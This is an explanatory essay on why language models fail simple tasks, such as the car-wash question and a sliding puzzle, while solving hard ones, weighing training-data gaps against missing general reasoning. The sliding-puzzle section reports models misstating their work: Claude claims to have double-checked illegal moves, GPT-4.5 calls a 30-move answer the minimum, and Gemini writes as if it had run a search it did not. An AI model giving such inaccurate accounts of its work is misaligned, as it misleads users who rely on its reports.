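# Why AI models fail simple tasks while solving hard ones: gaps in training data or missing general reasoning

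## Uneven skill in language models and two explanations for it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, solve mathematics problems that would stump most mathematicians but get some questions wrong that most adults answer at once. In June 2026 the best model in First Proof, a test of ten mathematics problems that no model had seen before, solved six, as Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026). Opper's *I want to wash my car* records a poll of four models from the same month. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car, two of them recommended walking. One of the two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, suggested walking over to drop off the keys, which would leave the car at home.

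The contrast also appears within a single model. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, complaining in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a hundred-thousand-line code base or find unknown security holes, yet told him to walk to the car wash. In one run that Opper recorded, Opus 4.7 voted for walking and gave several reasons. Its explanation ended by concluding that one must drive because the car has to be at the car wash, but the vote remained "walk".

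On July 25, 2024, Karpathy posted on X that he called this pattern "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a model that wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick replied that a 2023 paper he co-wrote had described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside AI's reach and others of seemingly similar difficulty outside it. Karpathy answered that he might have come across the phrase there (O'Toole (2026), *Phrase*, a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list). This section uses the plainer term "uneven skill" to mean strong performance on some tasks alongside failure on others that people find as easy or easier. The pattern is odd by human standards because a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), written for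 a general audience.

### The car-wash question

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful study of the question so far, traces its spread to a post on the social network Mastodon on February 15, 2026, in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, got the same advice about a repair shop 50 metres away.

Within days, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, put the question to 53 models, ten times each. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that five chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Thirty-three never did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other fifteen gave mixed answers, and GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. The reasoning behind some correct answers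 was no better than the reasoning behind wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on its first run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On ten later runs it gave much the same argument but concluded "walk".

By the summer, results had improved, though not consistently. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a June poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In July, four newer or updated models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, all chose "drive" in Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*. Fable 5 had chosen "walk" in June. The polls used slightly different wording and took only one answer per model, so the change could be chance. They also predate GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and, as OpenAI announced, has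 helped to solve long-open problems. These results suggest that by mid-2026 leading models often passed the question as originally worded, but a single pass is weak evidence that a model would pass again.

It is even weaker evidence about how models handle similar questions. By July millions of people had read about the car wash, and models could have learned the right answer from the internet. Li and colleagues therefore tested the July 2026 versions of ten models on everyday scenarios that, like the car wash question, pair a tempting cue (such as a short distance or a low price) with an unstated requirement that overrides it. The models did well on most of them. They did worst where an object has to be present at the destination. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

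Their study also shows why a correct answer is weak evidence. A model might choose "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to pick the cautious option whenever asked. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 100 scenarios, differing by a few words. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the reason to take the more laborious option. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but in 18% of trials it still chose the laborious option after the requirement was removed. Human raters did so about 10% of the time.

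In the most informative experiment, Li and colleagues took seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected and varied the distance to the car wash in steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. A model that applied the rule that the car must come along would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, in all seven models the preference for walking faded with distance along nearly the same curve as for the coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, but its curve had the same shape. It had a weaker preference for walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop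 10 metres away.

So the requirement does influence these models' answers, but only as one factor alongside distance, when it should decide the answer by itself. The experiment shows how answers depend on the question, but not the computation that produces them. The seven models are also not the strongest available.

### How developers train language models

Developers train a model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that came next more probable. A pattern that occurs in a million documents therefore influences the parameters far more than one that occurs in ten, and something that nobody has written down has no direct influence. *How ‘jagged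 intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (The Irish Times, 2026; first published in The New York Times) adds that the internet records what people do online and holds comparatively little about what happens in the physical world.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its initial training. An important part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model checks the attempts, and training makes the kind of output that passed more likely. RL needs a reliable check. Mathematics and code often have one, since an answer can be marked right or wrong and a program can be run against tests, so developers have built many practice problems in both. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives this as the reason models improve fastest at code and mathematics and stay uneven elsewhere. Practice at one kind of task can also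 improve performance at another, which researchers call transfer. Much of the disagreement between the two explanations is about how far transfer reaches, for example from geometry to errands, which is an empirical question.

Scaling means increasing model size, data or computation. The extra computation can go into training or into answering, when a model writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it replies. IBM's Chris Hay argues in *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* that the models that fail the challenge are typically small or have this "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results fit that only loosely. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right ten times out of ten, while Sonar Reasoning Pro, which is built to reason before it answers, was wrong all ten times.

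### What "simple" means

"Simple" can mean that people find the car-wash question easy, that it takes few steps, or that similar text is common. How surprising a model's failure is depends on the meaning.

Most people find the question easy, but not everyone does. When Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, 71.5% correctly chose "drive". That rate is about the same as GPT-5's and well above that of most of the 53 models.

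It certainly takes few steps. Wunderlich counts one: the car needs to be at the car wash, so you drive.

It is harder to say how common the question is in text. Advice to walk short distances is very common, and the wrong answers repeat its usual reasons about fuel, exercise and cold engines almost word for word. Hardly anyone writes that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, because readers already know it. Before February 2026, walk-or-drive questions where the usual advice is wrong were probably very rare.

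Other tasks combine these properties differently. Reciting a long speech from *Hamlet* word for word is hard for most people but easy for a model trained on thousands of copies of it. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers by hand uses only steps that children learn at school, but it takes many of them, and that exact pair of numbers probably appears in no document. An olympiad problem is hard for people and takes many steps, but textbooks, forums and RL exercises contain many similar problems. Karpathy's example of 9.11 and 9.9 is easy and short, but training text may mislead the model because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software version numbers.

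Models' uneven skill is much less puzzling if difficulty is measured by how rare the relevant text is in training data. Models do well on the kinds of tasks they were trained on, and people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks those are. The unevenness is still puzzling if difficulty is measured by the number of steps, because a system that can complete a proof with dozens of dependent steps should be able to handle one step about a car, unless something other than length makes that step hard.

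### The two explanations

According to the coverage account, models fail simple tasks because training covered those tasks too thinly. Coverage here means how densely the training data represents a task, including the facts it needs, the basic steps, the combinations of steps and the settings in which they occur. Hay's first question about the car wash, whether the models had seen this sort of question before, is about coverage.

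According to the missing-reasoning account, the models lack general reasoning, by which its proponents mean the ability to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem from its stated rules or from little experience, as people do when they learn a new board game. François Chollet, the researcher behind a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, says in the Irish Times article that AI "does not have general intelligence" but "a lot of different skills". Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

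The two explanations are compatible, and many people should probably accept both. A model with strong general reasoning could handle tasks its training data barely covered by working out what it had never seen, while a model with none could still look capable on tasks the data covered well. Gaps in the data would then determine where a model fails, and weak reasoning would explain why those gaps hurt performance so much. The remaining dispute is largely about how much relevant training a model needs before it can manage the rest unaided, and whether that amount is falling.

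The car wash example doesn't settle which explanation is right, partly because the models seem to have the missing fact. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 requests that each rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve models tested, identified the problem and declined to proceed in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went ahead anyway in 44%. Wu and colleagues deliberately selected requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Models that had gone along with a request could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the distracting task.

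A defender of the coverage account can reply that the training data covered the fact well but not its use in that setting. That is a fair reply, but one can call almost any failure a gap in some combination of fact and setting after it has happened. For the missing-reasoning account, using a known fact without being prompted is close to what general reasoning means. But a small change to the prompt is sometimes enough to produce the right answer, so the ability isn't wholly absent. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 100-metre version of the question, 20 times per condition. The model was never right when given only the question. It was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, and 30% of the time when Jo instead supplied details about the user's car and where it was parked.

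But Jo's question had no version in which walking was correct, so some of the gain could be a general shift towards driving. Li and colleagues' results support this concern. They tried three kinds of reasoning instruction on four models with their paired scenarios, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell when the requirement applied. That improvement was a few percentage points.

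Forecasters care which explanation is closer to the truth because each implies a different future for the remaining failures. If the failures come mostly from gaps in training data, developers can close each gap with more data and practice, and progress will depend on what they can collect and check. If the main cause is missing general reasoning, new failures should keep appearing on unfamiliar work until training produces that ability. Economists looking at the same evidence already lean different ways. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago told the article's reporters that "the valleys in the technology are closing", while Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto stressed that nobody reliably knows where the gaps are.

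## The case that simple tasks are thinly covered in training data

If gaps in training data explain why a model can write a proof and still tell someone to go to the car wash without the car, those gaps must be concentrated in things people find easy. There is good reason to expect this, because people write for readers who already know the easy things and so tend to leave them out.

### Why obvious things go unwritten

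The mismatch between how often something happens and how often people write about it is called reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, demonstrated it by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time". Phrases like "my eyes" outnumbered phrases like "my spleen" by almost 400 to 1, although nearly everyone has both. The United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes, but plane crashes came up in the text more than twice as often.

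Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern partly to a rule of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should say as much as their listener needs and no more. Nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it". People also prefer to write about what interests them, so they write about murder more than breathing. Some knowledge is rarely put into words because people are born with it or learn it by moving around in the world before they can talk. Their examples include the facts that an object can't be in two places at once and that going somewhere changes your location. The car-wash question depends on almost exactly this kind of knowledge.

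Grice's rule also leads people to explain hard problems in detail, while no textbook covers a task as simple as getting a car to a car wash. Readers of a calculus textbook don't yet know how to integrate by parts, so the author spells out the steps, and a confused student who asks on a forum may get several more worked answers.

However, text also implies much of what it doesn't state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Something mentioned less often than other things can also still be mentioned many times. The spleen's 47,000 mentions are probably enough for a model to learn that people have one. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models given impossible requests could often state the relevant fact when asked for it directly.

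So reporting bias is probably a poor explanation for missing facts in today's models, but it better explains why training data would lack examples of people using those facts. For example, someone might think "it's only 50 metres, I'll walk" and then remember that the car has to come too, but almost nobody would bother to write down such a small correction.

### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, extend this argument from facts to mental processes. Text records what people concluded and did, but much less of the thinking that got them there. The three researchers use "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, much as astronomers infer invisible matter from its gravity. They name six:

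- metacognition, which includes monitoring your own work and knowing what you can't do
- cognitive flexibility, such as dropping a strategy that keeps failing
- lifelong learning, or picking up new skills from little experience without losing old ones
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning about how people and objects behave
- emotional intelligence

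Some simple tasks happen only in private, and an insight happens once, so they leave few traces online. Mineault and colleagues argue that models are therefore unreliable at them, and that this makes the models' skills uneven.

The most concrete evidence from Mineault and colleagues is a small test. They asked each of three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) ten times to build a web application for practising three chess positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. None did so reliably. Most often a model wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for a board with draggable pieces but supplied illegal positions, such as one with White to move and Black already in check. One application had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. In longer sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, repeated feedback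 didn't get the model to change its approach. Mineault and colleagues expected newer models to get past this particular failure, and the three they tested are now a year old.

Mineault and colleagues also looked at how success falls as tasks get longer, using data from METR, an organisation that measures task length by how long people take. If a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For models since GPT-4 the ratio has been about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly on very long tasks, as you would expect from someone who notices and repairs mistakes. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length at which models succeed half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio barely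 moved. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models now make fewer mistakes per step but are still worse than people at recovering from them. The human figure may be misleading, though, because pooling people of different abilities also lowers the ratio, even if none of them recovers from mistakes.

The last evidence comes from two surveys. Mineault and colleagues sorted 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by the most advanced function each tests. Almost all tested nothing beyond functions like planning and logical reasoning, where AI has made partial progress. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle tests, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer support. The other survey covered 21 large collections of brain scans, most recorded during vision or language tasks, which AI already does well.

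Neither survey measures what is in the training data. The first covers what laboratories test, which matters because they tend to improve what they test. The second is weaker evidence about causes. Models didn't learn language from brain scans, so a shortage of scans can't explain why they lack metacognition. The shortage shows only that data for the proposed remedy doesn't exist yet. The central claim, that training text contains few traces of these functions, is plausible, but this work includes no count of them.

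Mineault and colleagues propose a remedy that would at least test the idea. They want to record people's spoken thoughts, eye movements and brain activity during tasks that rely on the six functions, starting with about 500 hours, and train models on the results. They say it is an open empirical question whether this would work. Their list of missing abilities overlaps heavily with what supporters of the missing-reasoning account say models lack, but the two sides disagree about the cause and the remedy. Mineault and colleagues would keep today's architectures and learning methods and change only the training data.

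### What laboratories choose to train on

Once laboratories make their own training material, coverage depends less on what people happen to write down. In *Verifiability*, one of several posts on this subject, Karpathy (2025) compares the checkable tasks that suit RL to the tasks that computers took over in the 1980s, such as typing and bookkeeping, which people could specify exactly.

By April 2026, Karpathy had added commercial value as a second factor. A model may get no practice at a task that is easy to check if the laboratory sees little money in it. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which an AI model drafted and Karpathy read over, gives chess as the example. GPT-4 played better chess than its predecessor, and he suggests, without giving figures, that this may have come from much more chess data in its training rather than from a general rise in intelligence.

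Chess separates the two factors. A program can check any position or move instantly, yet the models in the chess-app test still had trouble, which suggests that checkability is not enough. Karpathy's second factor could explain the trouble, since no laboratory has much reason to make its models practise composing chess puzzles. He also recalls that models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" until developers patched the problem. A laboratory can fix one embarrassing failure this way, but the patch may not fix similar failures.

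Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the practical work of extending a model's abilities as "piecemeal" in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch (2025). When a laboratory wants a model to handle a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, its researchers find or generate a lot of relevant data, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. Teaching a model to use a web browser takes even more work, because developers have to build many simulated environments in which it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

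Laboratories would have less reason to do this if broad ability followed automatically from general training. However, Ng's December 2025 letter is testimony from a well-informed observer, not a measurement. Ng also makes a point that favours the missing-reasoning explanation, which is that a typical person has seen vastly less text and practised far less than a frontier model, but can still generalise to a far wider range of tasks.

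### A model of the gaps

The economist Gans, who warned that nobody reliably knows where the gaps are, models how they would affect a user in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). The model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the correct answer at randomly scattered points, with an average density of λ (lambda) points per unit of length. For any task in between, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two nearest known answers. The true answers vary randomly between those points, in what mathematicians call Brownian motion, so the estimate is less reliable deep inside a gap.

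A task at distance *a* from the known point on its left and *b* from the one on its right has an expected squared error of *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of the gap. Its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

The average gap is 1/λ long, but a random task is more likely to land in a long gap because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gans weights each gap by its length and finds that the gap around a random task averages 2/λ. The average squared error that users encounter is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the error in a gap of average length.

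He illustrates it with a bridge whose pylons stand for known points and whose planks sag more over longer spans. The spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres and average 5 metres. Someone crossing 10 metres of bridge walks 2 metres on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

In this model, scaling means raising λ. Doubling the density of pylons shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres and halves the average error. But unless the pylons are also spaced more evenly, the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, and the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on them.

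| Bridge | Spans | Average span | Average span under the walker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 m and 8 m | 5 m | 6.8 m | 1.36 |
| Twice the pylons, same pattern | 1 m and 4 m | 2.5 m | 3.4 m | 1.36 |
| Original number, evenly spaced | 5 m and 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 1 |

With randomly scattered points, the ratio is 2 at any density. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while average scores improve. Targeted data of the kind Ng describes would help differently, by filling the longest gaps first.

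Failures can still become rarer when relative unevenness stays constant. If the walker can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres, the original bridge is unsafe for 80% of its length, while the one with twice the pylons is safe everywhere. Random spacing always leaves some long gaps, but the effect is similar. If a model fails whenever a task lies in a gap longer than 3 units, Gans's formulas imply that doubling λ from 1 to 2 cuts the failure rate from about 20% to under 2%. So a forecaster who accepts Gans's model should expect scaling to remove most failures at any fixed standard, while the weakest areas stay weak relative to the rest.

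In the basic version, the gaps also don't favor easy tasks over hard ones, because the points are equally dense on average everywhere. Reporting bias would have to make the coverage of easy tasks thinner. Gans mentions an extension in which density varies, so some regions stay hard even in a large system. If a developer adds more text of the same kind, a region with a hundredth of the usual coverage will still have a hundredth.

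### How a hard skill can come before an easy one

Gans's model describes a language model's gaps at one moment, while Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, describe the order in which training fills them. They suppose that a language model's abilities come in separate units, or "quanta", each a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. Training starts with the quanta that most often help the model predict the next word and ends with those that very rarely help.

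In the version for a fixed set of training data, a model needs a threshold number of examples, τ (tau), to learn a skill. If the data contains *D* examples and a fraction *p* of them use the skill, the model learns it once *D* × *p* reaches τ, regardless of how hard people find the skill.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs τ = 10,000 examples to learn a skill. One training example in a million uses integration by parts, and one in ten billion requires noticing that an errand is pointless unless you bring a particular object, such as the car. A data set of 100 billion examples then contains 100,000 of the first kind and 10 of the second, so the model learns only the first skill. Learning the second from the same kind of text would take a thousand times as much of it.

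Using the same threshold for every skill is a big simplification, since a complicated skill presumably takes more examples to learn. But integration by parts is 10,000 times as common in this example, so the model would still learn it first unless it takes more than 10,000 times as many examples.

To check that learning can work this way, Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each input contained a marker for the task and a string of 100 ones and zeros. The network had to report whether three positions in the string, which differed from task to task, held an odd or even number of ones. The most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. As data and network size grew, the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each task fairly suddenly, but the average error fell smoothly.

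The coverage account requires frequency to outweigh difficulty, but every task in that experiment was about equally hard. The experiment therefore shows only that frequency determines the order when difficulty is constant. The tasks also had little in common, so practice at one could hardly help with another.

The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by a very small model and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same skill. If skills follow the expected pattern, plotting group size against rank on logarithmic scales should give a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Most individual predictions improved gradually as models grew, whereas in the simplest version of the theory each improves in one jump. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything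 a model learns is discrete.

They also treat skills as independent, which later research gives reasons to doubt. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares their model with a "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the learning of the next, and finds that the domino model matches some published scaling measurements better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. An easy but rare skill might then need very few examples of its own once a model has learned its components. Taking the car to the car wash looks like such a skill, since its components are all common. How often the combined skill appears in training data would then be a poor guide to when a model learns it.

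### Whether coverage can be stretched to fit any failure

A critic can say that the coverage account can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can attribute any failure to a gap in the training data and any success to similar examples in it. Laboratories rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't check either claim. The theories don't help much. Gans calls his λ "agnostic about mechanism", meaning that it can go up because of more data, more parameters, or better internal representations that bring distant tasks closer together. The last of these is close to what other people mean by general reasoning.

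The objection holds against many explanations that people give after a failure, including the one above for the illegal chess positions, but not against predictions made in advance. Before looking at a model's scores, a proponent of the coverage account can say which kinds of examples should be rare and why. They can then count those examples, test the model, and add the missing ones to see whether that weakness shrinks.

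Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for this kind of gap in the training data of models that link images to text. They started from Grice's rule that people say no more than they need to, and reasoned that captions usually leave out where things are relative to each other, what comes before or after, how many there are, and what is absent. A fan might caption a photo "at the game today!" without saying how many people were there. They estimated that in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, 0.1% of captions expressed a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

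Next they gave multiple-choice questions that people find trivial to five sizes of OpenCLIP, a model trained on those captions. The scores broadly followed the counts:

| Skill | Estimated share of captions | OpenCLIP scores | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |

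The negation scores fell below chance because the models tended to ignore the word "not". The models did best at counting, the least rare skill, although the counting test images came from the training collection. Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP with different sizes and amounts of training, more computation didn't improve results on spatial relations or time.

Kamath and colleagues also showed that the gap comes from people's habits. When they asked people to caption 100 photographs with ordinary instructions, 2 captions contained a genuine negation and 2 a relation in time. When they explicitly asked for these, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. They also trained an existing model further on data in which 39% of examples involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

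So the coverage account can make testable predictions, and in this case they mostly held. The last step is the weakest, because a gain of about four points over ordinary data leaves most of the problem unsolved, and Kamath and colleagues tried it only for counting. Other researchers blame the way such models learn to match captions to images more than the captions themselves. The models are also old, and one of the 2024 models in the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 98.5% on spatial relations. Its training data is private, so nobody outside Google can say whether better coverage was the reason.

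The same procedure could work for text. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training data. For everyday errands, that would mean estimating how often people write about each type of unstated requirement that overrides the usual advice, then predicting which types models get wrong. Li and colleagues found that models did worst when an object had to be present at the destination. Predicting this result from counts made beforehand would be much better evidence than explaining it afterwards. Researchers have since tested the idea more directly by measuring accuracy on common and rare versions of the same problem and by training models on data with deliberate gaps.

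Even a correct prediction of where models fail would not explain τ, the number of examples a model needs to learn a skill. Michaud and colleagues assume that there is such a number. People seem to need far fewer examples, as Ng points out. A child who has never heard of a car wash can probably work out, after one sentence of explanation, that the car has to be there. The missing-reasoning account starts from the question of why a model needs so many more.

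## The case that models lack general reasoning

Someone who thinks models lack general reasoning can accept that the training data contains few examples of easy tasks. People have gaps in their experience too, but they can usually work out how to do things they have never practised.

### Skills and the ability to acquire them

We can safely conclude that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it using some general ability that would also work on other things. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that we can't conclude the same about a machine, because developers can produce any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. If he is right, a model's ability to write proofs is weak evidence of how well it will handle an errand.

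Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The definition has five parts, and he measures three of them using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output:

- Scope is the range of tasks under consideration, each weighted by how much people value it.
- Skill is the average score that the system reaches on a task after training.
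- Priors are the relevant things built into the system before training, as a share of the shortest program that solves the task.
- Experience is the relevant information in the training that is new to the system. If a fast learner absorbs a lesson in ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred, all hundred count for the slow learner.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when you already have the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

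Each task contributes skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience), and Chollet averages this over the scope. In the following made-up example, three learners reach the same skill of 1:

| Learner | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Trained on the test itself | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

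The third learner shows how the definition relates to coverage. Better coverage lowers generalization difficulty, so a model whose training covered every task would be extremely skilled but have an intelligence of zero under this definition. Although that is a strange result for such a useful machine, it makes sense if the goal is to know how a machine will cope with something its developers didn't anticipate.

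Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, only information relevant to a task counts against a model, so having read trillions of words about other things barely lowers its score. To show that language models are unintelligent in this sense, a critic has to show that they need more relevant practice than people do. That is hard because nobody knows how much of the training text is relevant to a given task.

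No one can calculate a real model's score on Chollet's measure of intelligence, because the measure relies on algorithmic complexity, which no general method can compute. It is also unclear which system counts as the learner. In one of Chollet's examples, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is only the skilled program it produces, but a finished language model can also learn from examples in its prompt. Chollet presents his definition of intelligence as one useful definition among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition but treats such efficiency as one manifestation of it.

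Chollet applied this distinction to current models in 2026, saying that AI has many skills but no general intelligence. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives an example from his latest puzzle test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with the help of software that people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need task-specific help from people when ordinary players manage without it.

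### Sotala's sliding puzzle

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025), Kaj Sotala bases his argument on simple tasks that models failed. His main example is a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid with six pieces and three empty squares. A piece can move up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the goal is to reach the target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

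| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

The answer is 15. Sun, Snake and Star each have to travel at least two squares, and Leaf, Bell and Flower at least three each, so no solution can be shorter. An online solver found one of exactly that length.

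Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, gave a solution in which Snake moved into an occupied square, vanished and later reappeared where it had been before. It wrote several times in its reasoning that it had double-checked the moves. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally at least once, and acknowledged that this was illegal when Sotala pointed it out. GPT-4.5 shuffled pieces until they matched the target and wrote that its 30 moves were the minimum.

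Sotala then started with the general question of how to find the smallest number of moves between two positions of such a puzzle. This time, the models discussed suitable search algorithms. One that works is breadth-first search, which lists every position reachable in one move, then every position reachable in two, and so on until the target appears. When Sotala gave Claude the puzzle in his next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

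So Claude could describe the right method and use it, but it didn't choose that method when given only the concrete puzzle. This resembles the earlier finding that models can often state a fact they have just ignored. Claude's two attempts are hard to compare, because only the successful one used code and Sotala doesn't say how often each result happened. In a reader's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same gap between describing a method and carrying it out. It described breadth-first search in detail, wrote as if it had run the search, and answered 23.

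Sotala is sure that a little training would fix every failure on his list, but he argues that the training the models already had should have been enough. They had surely seen many similar tasks, and a schoolchild with no special preparation could do many of the things they failed at. If so much related training doesn't carry over to tasks this simple, he doubts that models can handle the real novelty that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would face.

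Sotala accepts that gaps in training data explain each failure, but argues that this explanation is not enough. His argument depends on how similar the models' earlier training really was to the tasks they fail. He can't inspect the training data, so he infers the similarity from what else the models can do.

### Templates and models of the world

Sotala's explanation draws on Thane Ruthenis, another writer on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis thinks that a language model finds the closest match in a vast stock of template problems, fills in some details and solves that. People may also start from a template, but they can build a new model of the problem and keep correcting it until it fits. Ruthenis compares this to filling in an irregular shape. People have a pencil, which can fill any outline, while a language model has a box of paper cut-outs and needs a much bigger box for complicated outlines.

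The idea fits Sotala's attempts to write fiction with Claude. In one story, two federal agents had to investigate a haunted hospital, and Claude suggested that they pose as health and safety inspectors, even though they had the legal authority to enter openly. Investigators in fiction often go undercover. In another story, set in a society where most people were hundreds of years old, Claude kept giving a young character decades or centuries of experience. The idea also fits the experiment that varied the distance to the car wash, where the models seemed to be answering the common question about short trips with an adjustment for the car.

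*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that models are competent only on problems whose solutions are in their training data and on close variants of those problems. On this view, models seem to generalize further only because people have a poor idea of what the data contains. This is similar to Gans's bridge, and it predicts failures in the same places as the coverage account, but it differs on the remedy. Ruthenis accepts that a large enough stock of templates would eventually make models as reliable as people, but thought this would be ruinously expensive and that progress might level off at around GPT-4's capability.

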